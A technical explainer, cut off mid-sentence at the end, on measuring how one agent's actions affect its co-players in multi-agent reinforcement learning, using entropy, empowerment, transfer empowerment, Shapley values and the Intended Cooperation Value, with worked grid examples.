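# Measuring how one agent's actions shape its co-players' options: empowerment and information-theoretic Shapley values in multi-agent reinforcement learning

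## Agents, policies and the tools for attributing influence

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment. An agent is a program that observes a situation and picks an action. From time to time it receives a reward, a number that the training procedure uses to grade the outcome. Researchers have trained such agents on video games such as *StarCraft II* and *Dota 2*, simulated football and small grid puzzles.

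Agents in a team often share a single reward. When a simulated football team scores, the goal alone is not enough to identify which pass opened the defence or which player stood in the way. Credit assignment is the task of dividing an outcome among the agents that produced it, and most methods for it start from the rewards or from an estimate of them. An observer who is given a team of trained agents may have neither, and may be able to look up only the probability that each agent takes each available action in a given situation. After the team succeeds or fails, the observer wants to know which agents affected which others. The observer can see how the others' action probabilities shift after one agent moves. Much of the difficulty is in judging whether that shift was for the better, because the probabilities don't show this directly.

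### Markov games, policies and critics

The usual model of several agents acting at once is the Markov game, or stochastic game, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces to work by Lloyd Shapley in 1953 and to Michael Littman's version for reinforcement learning in 1994. The game's state is a full description of the situation at a given moment; on a grid, this might be the position of every agent and object. All agents choose their actions simultaneously, and their combined choice is called the joint action. The current state and joint action determine the probabilities of the next state, and each agent receives its own reward. "Markov" means that, given the current state and joint action, what happens next doesn't depend on earlier states or actions.

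A Markov game has a set of agents, a set of states, a set of actions $\mathcal{A}^i$ for each agent $i$, a transition probability $P(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a})$ of reaching state $s'$ when the agents take joint action $\mathbf{a}$ in state $s$, and a reward function $R^i$ for each agent. A discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The transition probability depends on the joint action as a whole. If two agents together push a crate that neither could move alone, the new state includes the crate's new position but nothing that separates one agent's push from the other's.

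An agent's policy, written $\pi^i(a \mid s)$, is the set of probabilities with which it picks each action in a given state. Its value function is the total discounted reward that it can expect from a state onwards if everyone keeps to their policies:

$$V^i(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R^i_t \;\Big|\; s_0 = s\right].$$

The agents do not start with this function, so in many systems a neural network learns to approximate it. This network is called the critic because training uses its estimates to judge the choices of a second network, the actor, which represents the policy.

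The type of game depends on how the agents' reward functions relate to one another. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) separates cooperative games, in which all agents share one reward function, from competitive games, in which the rewards sum to zero. Mixed-motive games combine the two, so agents may cooperate for a while and still pursue their own goals. An agent's co-players are all the other agents in the same game, whether teammates or opponents.

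Agents often cannot see the whole state. In the cooperative setting that Amato (2024) describes in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, each agent receives only local observations, and its policy assigns probabilities to actions based on its own history of those observations. One could train and run such a team as a single agent that chooses joint actions, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten agents with five actions each have nearly ten million joint actions. The arrangement Amato calls the most common avoids this by letting agents share information during training and then act separately. During training, a central critic may receive every agent's observations, or even the true state, and estimate the value of the joint behaviour, while each actor learns to choose actions using only its own agent's observations.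 This arrangement is also the main one in the video games that *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* covers, where agents have to respond in real time.

The finished agents run on their actors alone, so someone who deploys or inspects them may have the policies but no value estimates. If the critic is kept, its value estimates may still be wrong. An observer who measures influence from the policies' action probabilities relies on those probabilities being spread over several actions. If an agent is already certain of its action, a co-player's move either changes that action or leaves the probabilities unchanged. As Amato notes, a cooperative game of this kind always has a best joint policy in which every agent puts all its probability on a single action, whereas training methods that adjust action probabilities in small steps need policies that spread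 probability over several actions.

### Entropy, mutual information and channel capacity

Comparing policies calls for a measure of how uncertain a set of probabilities is, and the standard one comes from communication engineering. In 1948 Shannon, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, set out a general theory of how to reproduce at one point a message that originates at another, over a channel whose noise may corrupt it. The entropy of a random quantity $X$ is

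$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x) \log_2 p(x),$$

and its unit is the bit. A fair coin, with probabilities 0.5 and 0.5, has an entropy of exactly 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has less: the common outcome contributes 0.9 × 0.152 and the rare one 0.1 × 3.322, which makes 0.469 bits. A coin with two heads has entropy zero. The same formula applies to a policy. An agent that is equally likely to go up, down, left or right has an entropy of 2 bits, the most that four actions allow. Entropy depends only on how the probability is spread and not on which outcome is the likely one, so a coin that favours tails nine to one also has 0.469 bits.

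Mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty about one quantity from learning another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y),$$

where $H(X \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty about $X$ that remains, on average, once $Y$ is known. Suppose that somebody tosses the biased coin out of sight and a witness reports the result, but gets it wrong one time in ten. Before the report the uncertainty is 0.469 bits. If the witness reports heads, which happens 82 per cent of the time, heads becomes almost certain and the uncertainty falls to 0.095 bits. If the witness reports tails, matters get worse. A true tails and a mistaken report of heads are now equally likely, and the uncertainty rises to a full bit. The average over both reports is 0.258 bits, so the mutual information is 0.469 − 0.258 = 0.211 bits.

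A single observation can therefore leave an observer more uncertain than before. On average, though, observations never increase uncertainty, because mutual information is never negative. This distinction is easy to miss when the observation is a single action by one agent, which can raise or lower the entropy of a co-player's policy.

Channel capacity removes the dependence on the coin. Keep the same witness, with the same error rate, and give them a fair coin to report on: the uncertainty about the coin is now 1 bit, 0.469 bits remain after either report, and the mutual information is 0.531 bits. No other coin does better with this witness, so 0.531 bits is the capacity of the channel. In general,

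$$C = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y),$$

the largest mutual information obtainable by choosing the distribution of the inputs. The mutual information describes what did pass through the channel with a given source, and the capacity describes what could pass with the best one.

Mutual information and capacity also differ in what they imply about cause and effect. Mutual information is symmetric, so the report carries as much information about the coin as the coin does about the report. Two agents who react to the same whistle will have high mutual information between their actions even if neither affects the other. Capacity is defined for an input that someone can set at will, so it has a direction, from input to output. Empowerment, a measure of an agent's control over its surroundings, is a capacity whose input is the agent's own actions.

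### The Shapley value

Information theory can measure how much one agent's action influences another's, but it has no rule for dividing a joint effect among the agents who produced it. For that, researchers turn to cooperative game theory and the Shapley value, which Shapley also published in 1953.

The theory starts from a set $N$ of players and a characteristic function $v$, which assigns to every group of players, or coalition, a number for what it could achieve without the rest. It is not always possible to give each player their marginal contribution, the amount by which the payoff would fall if that player left, because these amounts can add up to more than the total payoff. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham give a simple example in *The Shapley Value*, in which a group earns 1 if everyone joins and 0 otherwise. Every player's marginal contribution is then 1, but there is only 1 to share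 among them.

Shapley's solution was to let the players join one at a time, record what each one adds on arrival, and average over all possible orders of joining. With $n$ players, the share of player $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\sigma}\bigl[v(B_\sigma + i) - v(B_\sigma)\bigr],$$

where $\sigma$ runs over all $n!$ orders, $B_\sigma$ is the coalition of players who arrive before $i$ in that order, and $B_\sigma + i$ is the same coalition once $i$ has joined. The term in brackets is what $i$ adds on arrival. Many orders put the same coalition ahead of $i$. If it has $k$ members, they can arrive in $k!$ orders and the remaining players can follow in $(n-k-1)!$ orders, so what $i$ adds to that coalition enters the average $k!\,(n-k-1)!$ times. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, later described this average as a player's expected marginal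 worth to a randomly formed coalition.

When two players earn 1 only if both join, the first to arrive adds nothing and the second adds 1. Averaged over the two possible orders, each player's share is 1/2. Jackson and colleagues also describe unequal partners who would earn 1 and 2 on their own and 4 together. The partner who earns 1 alone adds 1 when first and 2 when second, for a share of 1.5. The other adds 2 when first and 3 when second, for a share of 2.5.

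The Shapley value is the only division that satisfies four axioms. Efficiency requires that the shares add up to $v(N)$, the payoff of the full group. Symmetry requires that two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same share. The null player axiom gives nothing to a player who adds nothing to any coalition. Additivity requires that when two games with the same players are combined, each player's share equals the sum of their shares in the separate games.

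The example of the two partners shows why the axioms allow only one answer. Their game is the sum of three simpler games: one has value 1 whenever the weaker partner is present, one has value 2 whenever the stronger partner is present, and one has value 1 only when both are present. In each of the first two games, the other partner makes no difference and so gets nothing, and efficiency gives the full value to the partner who matters. In the third, symmetry and efficiency split the value equally. By additivity, each partner's share of the original game is the sum of their shares in the three simpler ones, so the weaker partner gets 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 and the stronger gets 2 + 0.5 = 2.5, as before. Every game can be broken up in this way, though some of the pieces may be negative, so the axioms determine the shares in every game.

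Shapley used three axioms. In the version Sobolev gives in *Shapley value*, the efficiency axiom applies to any coalition that contains every player who affects the payoffs, so players outside it get zero. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, showed that the axioms determine a game's value even if they are applied only to its subgames (the games among subsets of its players) and to the sums and differences of those subgames, rather than to all games.

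The axioms guarantee a consistent division of whatever $v$ measures, but they don't determine what it should measure. If $v$ has little to do with helping, the shares will also have little to do with it. Computing the shares can also be demanding, since ten players have 1,024 possible coalitions and can join in more than 3.6 million orders.

The freedom in choosing $v$ has let researchers use the formula far from economics. In explainable machine learning, the players are often the input features of a predictive model, and the payoff of a set of features is the expected prediction given those features alone. This payoff leaves out a feature's effect on uncertainty. In an example from *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (Watson, O'Hara and colleagues, 2023), one feature sets the average of an outcome and another sets its spread. The usual payoff gives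 all the credit to the first, although the second determines how far anyone should trust the prediction. The paper therefore replaces the expected prediction with the entropy of the outcome given the known features, or with the negative of that entropy. With the negative version, a feature's credit is the uncertainty it removes, measured in bits. The scores are for a single case rather than an average over cases, so a feature's credit can also be negative, as it would be for the report of tails in the coin example. To apply this to a group of agents, one puts the agents in place of the features and a co-player's next action in place of the prediction.

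### The key and the lock

A grid example from Selmonaj, Strupl, Szehr and Antonucci illustrates this kind of influence. Player 1 steps on a key cell, which opens a lock and gives player 2 a path to the target. No player has reached the target or earned a reward yet, but player 2 has a new option, and its policy should reflect that if it has learned the game well. Suppose its policy changes as follows, with probabilities invented for illustration.

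| Player 2's action | Before player 1's step | After player 1's step |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Down | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Left | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Right | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Player 2 was leaning towards going down and is now close to settled on going left. An observer can see from the two columns, without using any reward, that its preferred move has changed and that it has become more certain, but not that left is a good move. That requires knowing about the lock, because an opponent who cornered player 2 and left it one way out could produce exactly the same columns.

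If the lock bars the only way to the target, and reaching the target gives the team a reward of 1, this is the game in which both must join, and the Shapley value gives each player 1/2. That calculation requires the reward. The Intended Cooperation Value instead uses the change that an agent's action causes in its co-players' action probabilities, averaged over different orders of play in the style of the Shapley value. Selmonaj and colleagues proposed it to study how trained agents affect one another when no reward or value signal is available. Their paper appeared on arXiv in August 2025 and in a proceedings volume in October 2025.

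## Empowerment between agents

When player 1 steps on the key, player 2's action probabilities change, and so do the places player 2 can reach. Empowerment measures the second change. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 and defined it, without reference to the agent's goals, as the channel capacity from the agent's actions to its own later sensor readings. An agent therefore has high empowerment when it can bring about many different situations and tell them apart. In *Empowerment* (2013), Salge, Glackin and Polani treat the measure as a proxy for preparedness because, all else being equal, having more options is better, even before one knows what they will be for.

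### What an agent could do

The calculation treats each sequence of $n$ actions as a single input, fixed in advance, and the sensor reading after the last action as the output. The $n$-step empowerment in state $s$ is then

$$\mathcal{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\, O \mid s),$$

where $O$ is that final reading. The state matters here. Suppose that pressing a button opens the left of two doors in half of all states and the right one in the other half, and that leaving it alone opens the opposite door. In any given state the agent decides which door opens, so it has 1 bit of empowerment. An observer who pools all the states sees each door open half the time whatever the agent does, and arrives at zero.

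In a deterministic world, each action sequence leads to exactly one sensor reading, and empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different readings the agent can produce. Klyubin and colleagues first illustrated this in a maze, where the agent could move north, east, south or west, or stay put. On open floor, the agent can reach 5 cells in one step, so its one-step empowerment is 2.32 bits. The 25 possible two-step sequences lead to only 13 different cells, so its two-step empowerment is 3.70 bits. At the bottom of a dead end, the agent can only stay or go back, so its one-step empowerment is 1 bit.

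Counting no longer works if the results of actions are partly random. The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm then finds the best distribution over actions by repeated correction. It starts with equal probabilities and computes, for each action $a$,

$$d(a) = \sum_o p(o \mid a, s)\, \log_2 \frac{p(o \mid a, s)}{\sum_{a'} p(a')\, p(o \mid a', s)},$$

which measures how far the outcomes of that action differ from the average outcome. It multiplies the probability of each action by $2^{d(a)}$, rescales the results so that they add up to 1, and repeats. The average of $d(a)$ is the current estimate of empowerment, and the algorithm stops once this estimate barely changes.

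An agent can step left, step right, or jump and land on either side with equal chance. The outcome distribution of each step differs from the average distribution by 1 bit, while that of the jump matches it, so every round doubles the probability of each step relative to the jump. The empowerment estimate rises from 0.67 bits to 0.80, 0.89 and 0.94, and approaches 1 bit as the jump's probability approaches zero.

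The action distribution that the algorithm finds may differ from the agent's behaviour. In this example, an agent that always steps left has an empowerment of 1 bit, the same as one that uses both sides, because the maximum is taken over all possible action distributions and the agent's policy does not appear in the formula. Empowerment therefore measures potential influence. Salge and colleagues also require the channel to be causal, so to find the probabilities $p(o \mid a, s)$, one must set the action from outside or rule out a common cause of the action and the reading.

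Computing empowerment requires choosing a horizon $n$, and a longer one is not always more informative. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (Schneider, Krug and colleagues, 2025) computes empowerment across a gridworld for 1, 3, 5 and 32 steps. At 32 steps the agent can get from almost any cell to almost any other, so the values are nearly the same everywhere and no longer distinguish open positions from confined ones. To address this, the paper sums empowerment over all horizons, with smaller weights for the longer ones.

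### Feedback and plasticity

An agent that observes what happens can adjust its later actions. Salge and colleagues cite an example by Philippe Capdepuy in which such feedback increases empowerment, but feedback also makes influence harder to measure. If the environment shows heads or tails at random and the agent always repeats what it saw last, the actions and observations have $n-1$ bits of mutual information over $n$ steps. Yet the agent has no control over the observations, because all the influence runs from them to the actions.

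Directed information, which James Massey introduced in 1990, separates the two directions. From actions to observations it is

$$I(A_{1:n} \to O_{1:n}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(A_{1:i};\, O_i \mid O_{1:i-1}).$$

Each term measures how much the actions so far improve prediction of the current observation, given all earlier observations. In the coin example, every term is zero. Capdepuy's closed-loop empowerment is the largest directed information an agent can achieve when it may respond to what it sees.

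The $n-1$ bits that flow the other way measure how far observations shape the agent. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) calls this plasticity and defines it as the largest directed information from observations to actions over a given set of environments. The paper also extends directed information to link any two stretches of time. Agents and environments are formally alike in this framework, because each receives a history of symbols and emits the next one. An agent's plasticity therefore equals its environment's empowerment, and its empowerment equals its environment's plasticity.

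In a two-player game, each player is the other's environment. Abel and colleagues give the example of Alice and Bob playing poker, where each observes the other's actions. Alice's empowerment over what she observes therefore equals Bob's plasticity, so she can influence what she observes only if Bob's actions respond to hers.

They also prove an upper limit on the sum of an agent's empowerment and its plasticity, which depends on how long the interaction lasts and how many actions and observations are available. They illustrate the trade-off with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a lever and a light. In the leftmost room, the lever has no effect and the light changes at random, so the mouse receives the most new information and has no control. In the rightmost room, the lever controls the light completely, so the light gives the mouse no new information. The limit applies only when both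 quantities are measured over the same intervals of time, so an agent can alternate between observing and controlling.

### Three quantities and one door

An agent's own empowerment is easy to confuse with two measures of its influence on a co-player. One is transfer empowerment, the channel capacity from the agent's actions to the co-player's later observations or actions. The other is how many bits the co-player's own empowerment rises or falls by when the agent acts.

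Suppose that nothing is random, and that player 2 can reach 4 cells while a door is shut and 8 once player 1 opens it. Opening the door raises player 2's own empowerment from $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits to $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits, so player 1's effect on it is a gain of 1 bit. Transfer empowerment is calculated by comparing player 1's two options, opening the door and leaving it shut. If player 2 always goes left when the door is open and down when it is shut, its next action reveals which option player 1 took. The transfer empowerment is then 1 bit when both options are equally likely, which is the maximum for two options. If the door is all that player 1 can affect, player 1's own empowerment is 1 bit when it can see the door and zero when it cannot.

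The gain and the transfer empowerment are both 1 bit only because of the numbers in the example. Small changes to the scenario make them differ.

| Player 1's options | Player 2's next action | Player 2's own empowerment if player 1 acts | Player 1's transfer empowerment over that action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a shut door or leave it | Left if open, down if shut | Rises from 2 to 3 bits | 1 bit |
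| Open a shut door or leave it | Down in either case | Rises from 2 to 3 bits | 0 bits |
| Shut an open door or leave it | Left if open, down if shut | Falls from 3 to 2 bits | 1 bit |

Transfer empowerment is the same whether player 1 gives player 2 more room or takes it away. The change in player 2's own empowerment distinguishes those cases, but more room does not always help player 2. The four extra cells may be useless to it, and its target may lie in a dead end. Salge and colleagues acknowledge the same problem for a single agent, which will not seek out a goal state with low empowerment if it maximises its own empowerment.

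### Influence on what another agent senses or does

Salge and Polani introduced transfer empowerment in 2017 as the capacity from one agent's actions to another agent's sensors. In the door example it is 1 bit as soon as player 2 can see the door, whatever player 2 then does. A later version, by van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*, ends the channel at the other agent's actions:

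$$\mathcal{E}^{k \to j}(s_t) = \max_{\omega^k} I(A^j_{t+1};\, A^k_t \mid s_t).$$

Here $\omega^k$ is a hypothetical policy for agent $k$, used only to compute the capacity, while agent $j$ keeps its real policy. The formula thus combines $k$'s possible actions with $j$'s actual responses. Any influence must pass through $j$'s sensors and then its policy, so the capacity is zero if $j$ sees the door but ignores it.

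Agents trained together often come to rely on their partners behaving in a particular way, and fail when a partner changes. Transfer empowerment was added to the training reward to make agents more responsive to their partners. Other researchers had tried rewarding the mutual information between the agents' actual actions, which they called social influence, but that reward would penalise agents for settling on a single good action. Transfer empowerment can stay high in that case, as long as $j$ would still react if $k$ did something else.

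van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2022), in *Reliably Re-Acting to Partner's Actions with the Social Intrinsic Motivation*, estimated the quantity with a neural network that learns to guess agent $k$'s action from agent $j$'s reply. Better guesses give a higher estimate, which is a lower bound on the mutual information. They tested the method on a speaker that knows the target and a listener that has to walk to it. The easiest task has three symbols for three coloured landmarks, so the speaker can simply name the right one. A harder task has five symbols for six landmarks without colours. One symbol then carries at most 2.32 bits, whereas picking out one of six landmarks takes 2.58. The speaker does better to give directions, and for that it must keep reacting to the listener's position.

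Performance improved with the extra reward in three such scenarios, according to the 2022 paper. The agents still received the ordinary team reward. Van der Heiden and colleagues point out that empowerment does not measure whether a reaction is good, so the agents had to learn that from the team reward.

The number of pairs also grows with the square of the number of agents. For larger groups, the 2020 paper therefore proposes joint empowerment, the channel capacity from the agents' combined actions to the next state. The computation required grows only linearly with the number of agents, but the result is a single value for the whole group, so it doesn't measure how much any one agent influences another.

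### Raising or lowering another agent's empowerment

Video-game designers have a use for the third quantity, an agent's effect on another's own empowerment. In 2016 Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton built a companion character that acted to raise the human player's empowerment as well as its own. Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018), in *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, changed a sign to turn the companion into an adversary. Their character picks the action with the highest expected value of

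$$\alpha_A\, \mathcal{E}^{\text{own}} + \alpha_P\, \mathcal{E}^{\text{player}} + \alpha_T\, \mathcal{E}^{\text{transfer}},$$

with default weights of 0.5, −0.5 and 0.1. It looks three steps ahead and assumes that the player moves at random.

The adversary tries to reduce the player's options, yet its weight on transfer empowerment is positive. This weight is meant to keep the adversary close enough to affect what the player perceives, so that if it cannot restrict the player now, it has a better chance later. An agent can therefore seek transfer empowerment over someone in order to harm them.

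A wounded character can often still make every move, so its empowerment over a short lookahead does not fall. Guckelsberger and colleagues therefore added a rule that made actions fail more often as a character's health declined, so that damage reduced its control. In a qualitative study of the resulting behaviour in a turn-based dungeon game, they found that the same formula produced sensible adversaries after they had changed the levels, the game's rules and the characters' abilities.

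### Choice measured from another agent's behaviour

Computing another agent's empowerment requires knowing its available actions and simulating where each would lead. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) wanted a substitute that an assistant could learn by watching. The assistant would help another agent, the leader, without knowing the leader's goal. It would do so by increasing the leader's options, on the assumption that more options help with most goals.

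The leader's choice can be measured in three ways. Discrete choice is the number of states that the leader can reach within $n$ steps. Entropic choice is the entropy of the leader's state after $n$ steps, and it never exceeds the logarithm of discrete choice. Immediate choice is the entropy of the leader's policy in the current state, and computing it requires no simulation.

Entropic choice reduces to immediate choice if the horizon is a single step and no two actions lead to the same next state. If each action also has only one possible outcome, the probability of each next state equals the probability of the action that leads there, so the two entropies are equal. Franzmeyer and colleagues concede that these conditions often fail in complex environments, but they still found the measure useful.

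All three measures depend on the leader's actual policy, while empowerment does not. A leader who has four open directions but always goes left has a one-step empowerment of 2 bits and an immediate choice of zero. In the key-and-lock example, player 2's immediate choice falls from 1.57 to 0.85 bits when the lock opens, even though player 2 has gained a path.

Franzmeyer and colleagues ran their first experiments on small grids with an apple for the leader. They trained the leader, froze its policy, and then trained the assistant to maximise the leader's choice. In one layout, a door between the leader and the apple stayed open only while the assistant stood on a switch. With a long horizon and a high weight on the future, the assistant went to the switch and the leader got the apple. With a short horizon and a low weight, the assistant learned nothing useful and the leader failed.

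In the other layout, the apple lay at the end of a dead-end corridor, and the leader could fetch it without help. With a long horizon, the assistant again behaved well and kept out of the way. With a short horizon and a high weight on the future, it stood in the entrance and blocked the leader, because the leader would have few options inside the corridor. The objective itself led the assistant to protect the leader's options at the expense of the leader's goal.

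An older method by Du and colleagues (2020), which used a simulator to estimate empowerment itself, did no better on these grids. Franzmeyer and colleagues tried it with three horizons. It opened the door only with a horizon of 3 steps, and at that horizon it blocked the corridor, so none of the three gave the right behaviour in both layouts.

The next experiments used two larger games and measured immediate choice to save computation. In level-based foraging, two agents have to stand at the same apple together to collect it. A leader with a cooperative partner had 55.3 per cent of the maximum immediate choice and earned 94.3 per cent of the reward. With a partner that acted at random, the figures were 19.1 and 4.0 per cent. Both differences could simply reflect the better partner. Training an assistant to raise the leader's choice was a more direct test, and this assistant performed about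 as well as one that received the leader's reward. In a game of tag, three assistants trained to raise the leader's choice learned to shield it from its pursuers. They did better than assistants trained on the leader's own reward, possibly because choice gives feedback at every step, while the leader is penalised only when it is caught.

The results support choice as an objective in both larger games. But Franzmeyer and colleagues computed the leader's choice directly from its policy, so the results do not show that an assistant could have estimated it from observation alone.

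### Many agents as an interference channel

When several agents try to control their own futures at once, they interfere with one another. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) models this as an interference channel, a standard model of several senders and receivers whose signals disturb one another. Each agent's actions are a signal to its own future state, and the other agents' actions add noise to that signal. To make the problem solvable for continuous motion, the paper approximates the system by its response to small pushes around the path it would follow if no agent acted.

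In the simplest case, with two agents that each control one number, agent 1's empowerment in bits is

$$\mathcal{E}^{1} = \tfrac{1}{2} \log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{f_{11}^2 P_1}{\sigma^2 + f_{12}^2 P_2}\right).$$

The factors $f_{11}$ and $f_{12}$ measure how sensitive agent 1's future state is to its own action and to agent 2's. $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the agents' power budgets, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise in agent 1's sensor. With a signal of strength 3 and sensor noise of strength 1, agent 1 has 1 bit of empowerment. Interference of strength 2 from agent 2 reduces this to half a bit.

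With richer actions, an agent must also divide its power among different patterns of movement. Water-filling gives the most power to the patterns that come through most clearly and none to those the noise would drown out. Each agent's allocation affects the noise the others face, so the algorithm recomputes the allocations in turn until they reach a Nash equilibrium, where no agent could gain by changing its own. The agents then act to increase either their own empowerment or that of another agent the experimenter has chosen.

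Shah and colleagues first tried this on two pendulums joined at their tips by an elastic tendon. Each agent turned its own hinge and sensed only its own angle. When one was much stronger, it tended to swing upright and hold the other down through the tendon. Agents of similar strength could both reach the upright position, though each then generally had less empowerment than a single dominant agent would. If the right-hand agent acted to increase the left-hand agent's empowerment instead of its own, the left one got upright at many strengths where it would otherwise have failed. A stronger helper could help even weaker partners do this.

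The second system was a flock of 125 agents that moved at constant speed and tended to turn towards their neighbours' headings. Without further control, the flock soon flew in one direction, and average empowerment fell as the agents lost control over their own headings. When each agent steered to increase its own empowerment, the flock organised itself into two streams that moved in opposite directions. The headings almost completely cancelled out on average, and empowerment stayed well above that of the ordinary flock. In a separate run with 100 agents, 99 acted to increase the empowerment of the remaining one, the leader. They lined up with one another, and the leader moved against them.

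The outcome depends on what the agents sense. Shah and colleagues contrast their flock with a 2019 model by Charlesworth and Turner, in which each agent tried to keep as many different views as possible open to it. Those agents stayed together and flew in the same direction. A drive to keep options open therefore predicts no particular group behaviour until someone specifies which options count.

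### Instrumental empowerment

The interference channel counts a co-player's influence as noise, whereas an observer who wants to know who affected whom needs to measure that influence directly. For this purpose Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define the instrumental empowerment of agent $i$ over co-player $j$ as

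$$\mathcal{E}^{j}(s, i) = \max_{\pi^i} I(A^j;\, A^i \mid s).$$

Despite its name, the quantity is a form of transfer empowerment. Its formula is nearly the same as that of the action-to-action version van der Heiden and colleagues used in training, differing mainly in timing. They used $j$'s action in the next round of play, while Selmonaj and colleagues use the action that $j$'s policy would favour once $i$'s part of the current joint move has taken effect. Neither version measures how many states $j$ can reach.

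In the key-and-lock example, suppose that player 1 can either step on the key or wait, and that waiting leaves player 2's probabilities unchanged. Player 1's instrumental empowerment is then about 0.37 bits. It was a full bit in the door example because player 2's reply revealed exactly what player 1 had done. Here player 2 sometimes goes left even when the lock is shut, so its move only partly reveals player 1's action.

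If the two sets of probabilities were swapped, so that stepping on the key made player 2 less certain, instrumental empowerment would still be 0.37 bits. Because it is never negative, its sign cannot distinguish help from hindrance, unlike that of the change in the certainty score that Selmonaj and colleagues connect with it, which can fall as well as rise.

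## Isolating one agent's action and averaging over orders of play

Instrumental empowerment covers everything an agent might do to a co-player, whereas the Intended Cooperation Value (ICV) scores what the agent did. To compute it, an observer has to isolate the effect of one agent's action on the game. This is hard in a Markov game because each move from one state to the next is a single transition that combines the effects of all the agents' actions.

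Selmonaj and colleagues illustrate the problem by adding a third player to the key-and-lock grid. Player 3 stands beside the lock cell and can enter it once player 1 has opened the lock. Suppose player 1 opens the lock and player 3 enters the cell in the same joint move, and player 2's probability of going left rises from 0.20 to 0.50 (again with invented numbers). The open lock may have raised the probability by 0.65, while player 3 lowered it by 0.35 by blocking the way. Or the open lock may have raised it by 0.30, and player 3 made no difference. Under both explanations, the states and player 2's probabilities before and after the move are the same. To tell the explanations apart, we need player 2's probabilities in a state where player 1 has moved and player 3 has not, but the log of the game contains no such state.

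### One sub-step at a time

The Sequential Value Markov Game supplies the missing states. It keeps the original game's agents, states, actions and starting-state distribution, but replaces the joint transition probability with a separate one for each agent, $P^i(s' \mid s, a^i)$, which depends only on the current state and that agent's action. It adds a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over the $n!$ orders in which $n$ agents can act. It has no reward function, because the original game gives rewards only after all agents have acted.

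All agents still observe the state $s_t$ and choose their actions at the same time. The model then draws an order $\sigma$ from $\mathcal{D}$ and processes the chosen actions one by one, each in its own sub-step. The first agent's action leads to the intermediate state $s_{t,(1)}$, the second agent's to $s_{t,(2)}$, and so on until $s_{t,(n)}$, which is the next state $s_{t+1}$ of the original game. The model draws a new order for each joint move, though $\mathcal{D}$ may put all its weight on a single order.

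Selmonaj and colleagues assume that the state consists of one component per agent, and that a sub-step changes only the component of the agent whose action it processes. The component of agent $i$ after $k$ sub-steps is then

$$s^i_{t,(k)} = \begin{cases} s^i_{t+1} & \text{if agent } i \text{ is among the first } k \text{ in the order,}\\ s^i_t & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Every intermediate state is therefore a mixture of old and new components. With three agents and the order 3, 1, 2, the sequence looks like this:

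| State | Agent 1's component | Agent 2's component | Agent 3's component |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s_{t,(0)} = s_t$ | Old | Old | Old |
| $s_{t,(1)}$ | Old | Old | New |
| $s_{t,(2)}$ | New | Old | New |
| $s_{t,(3)} = s_{t+1}$ | New | New | New |

In the lock example, the observer would take an order where player 1 acts before player 3 and query player 2's policy in the state between their sub-steps. If player 2's probability of going left is 0.85 in that state, player 1 raised it by 0.65 and player 3 lowered it by 0.35.

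### Fixing the actions

All the agents choose their actions at $s_t$, before the first sub-step, so an agent late in the order does not respond to what the earlier agents did. Because policies respond to states, a causal diagram of the sequence would normally have an arrow from each intermediate state to the next agent's action, which would misdescribe the game. Selmonaj and colleagues remove these arrows with an intervention, as defined in Judea Pearl's theory of causality. The operation $\mathrm{do}(A^i_t = a^i_t)$ sets the action to the one the agent chose and deletes every arrow leading into it, while preserving the action's effect on later states.

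This also removes common causes from the comparison. If players 1 and 2 react to the same whistle, the whistle is part of the state both before and after player 1's sub-step, so it cannot account for a difference between the two.

The intervention leaves the co-players' policies free to respond. The observer looks up what player 2 would probably do in the intermediate state, even though player 2 has already chosen its action for this joint move and may be going down whether or not the lock opens. Selmonaj and colleagues hold that player 1 still deserves credit for intending to open the path, which explains the word "Intended" in the name. But the calculation doesn't include player 1's aims, so player 1 would get the same credit for stepping on the key by accident.

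Each comparison is between the state before and after an agent acts, so an action that leaves the state unchanged gets no credit. In Franzmeyer and colleagues' work, an assistant held a door open for a leader by standing on a switch. The assistant could gain credit for stepping onto the switch and lose some for stepping off, but it would get none for standing there.

### Online and offline use

In online use, the observer reads the intermediate states from the environment while the environment processes the actions. Many environments pass through such states because software for "simultaneous" games generally updates the agents one at a time in some internal order, unless it uses complex parallelisation (Terry, Grammel and colleagues, 2020, *Agent Environment Cycle Games*).

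Selmonaj and colleagues require the environment to have an internal order of this kind. They also require the single-agent transitions to reproduce the joint one when averaged over orders and summed over the possible intermediate states. For two agents and equally likely orders, with $x$ for the intermediate state and $s'$ for the next state of the game, this means

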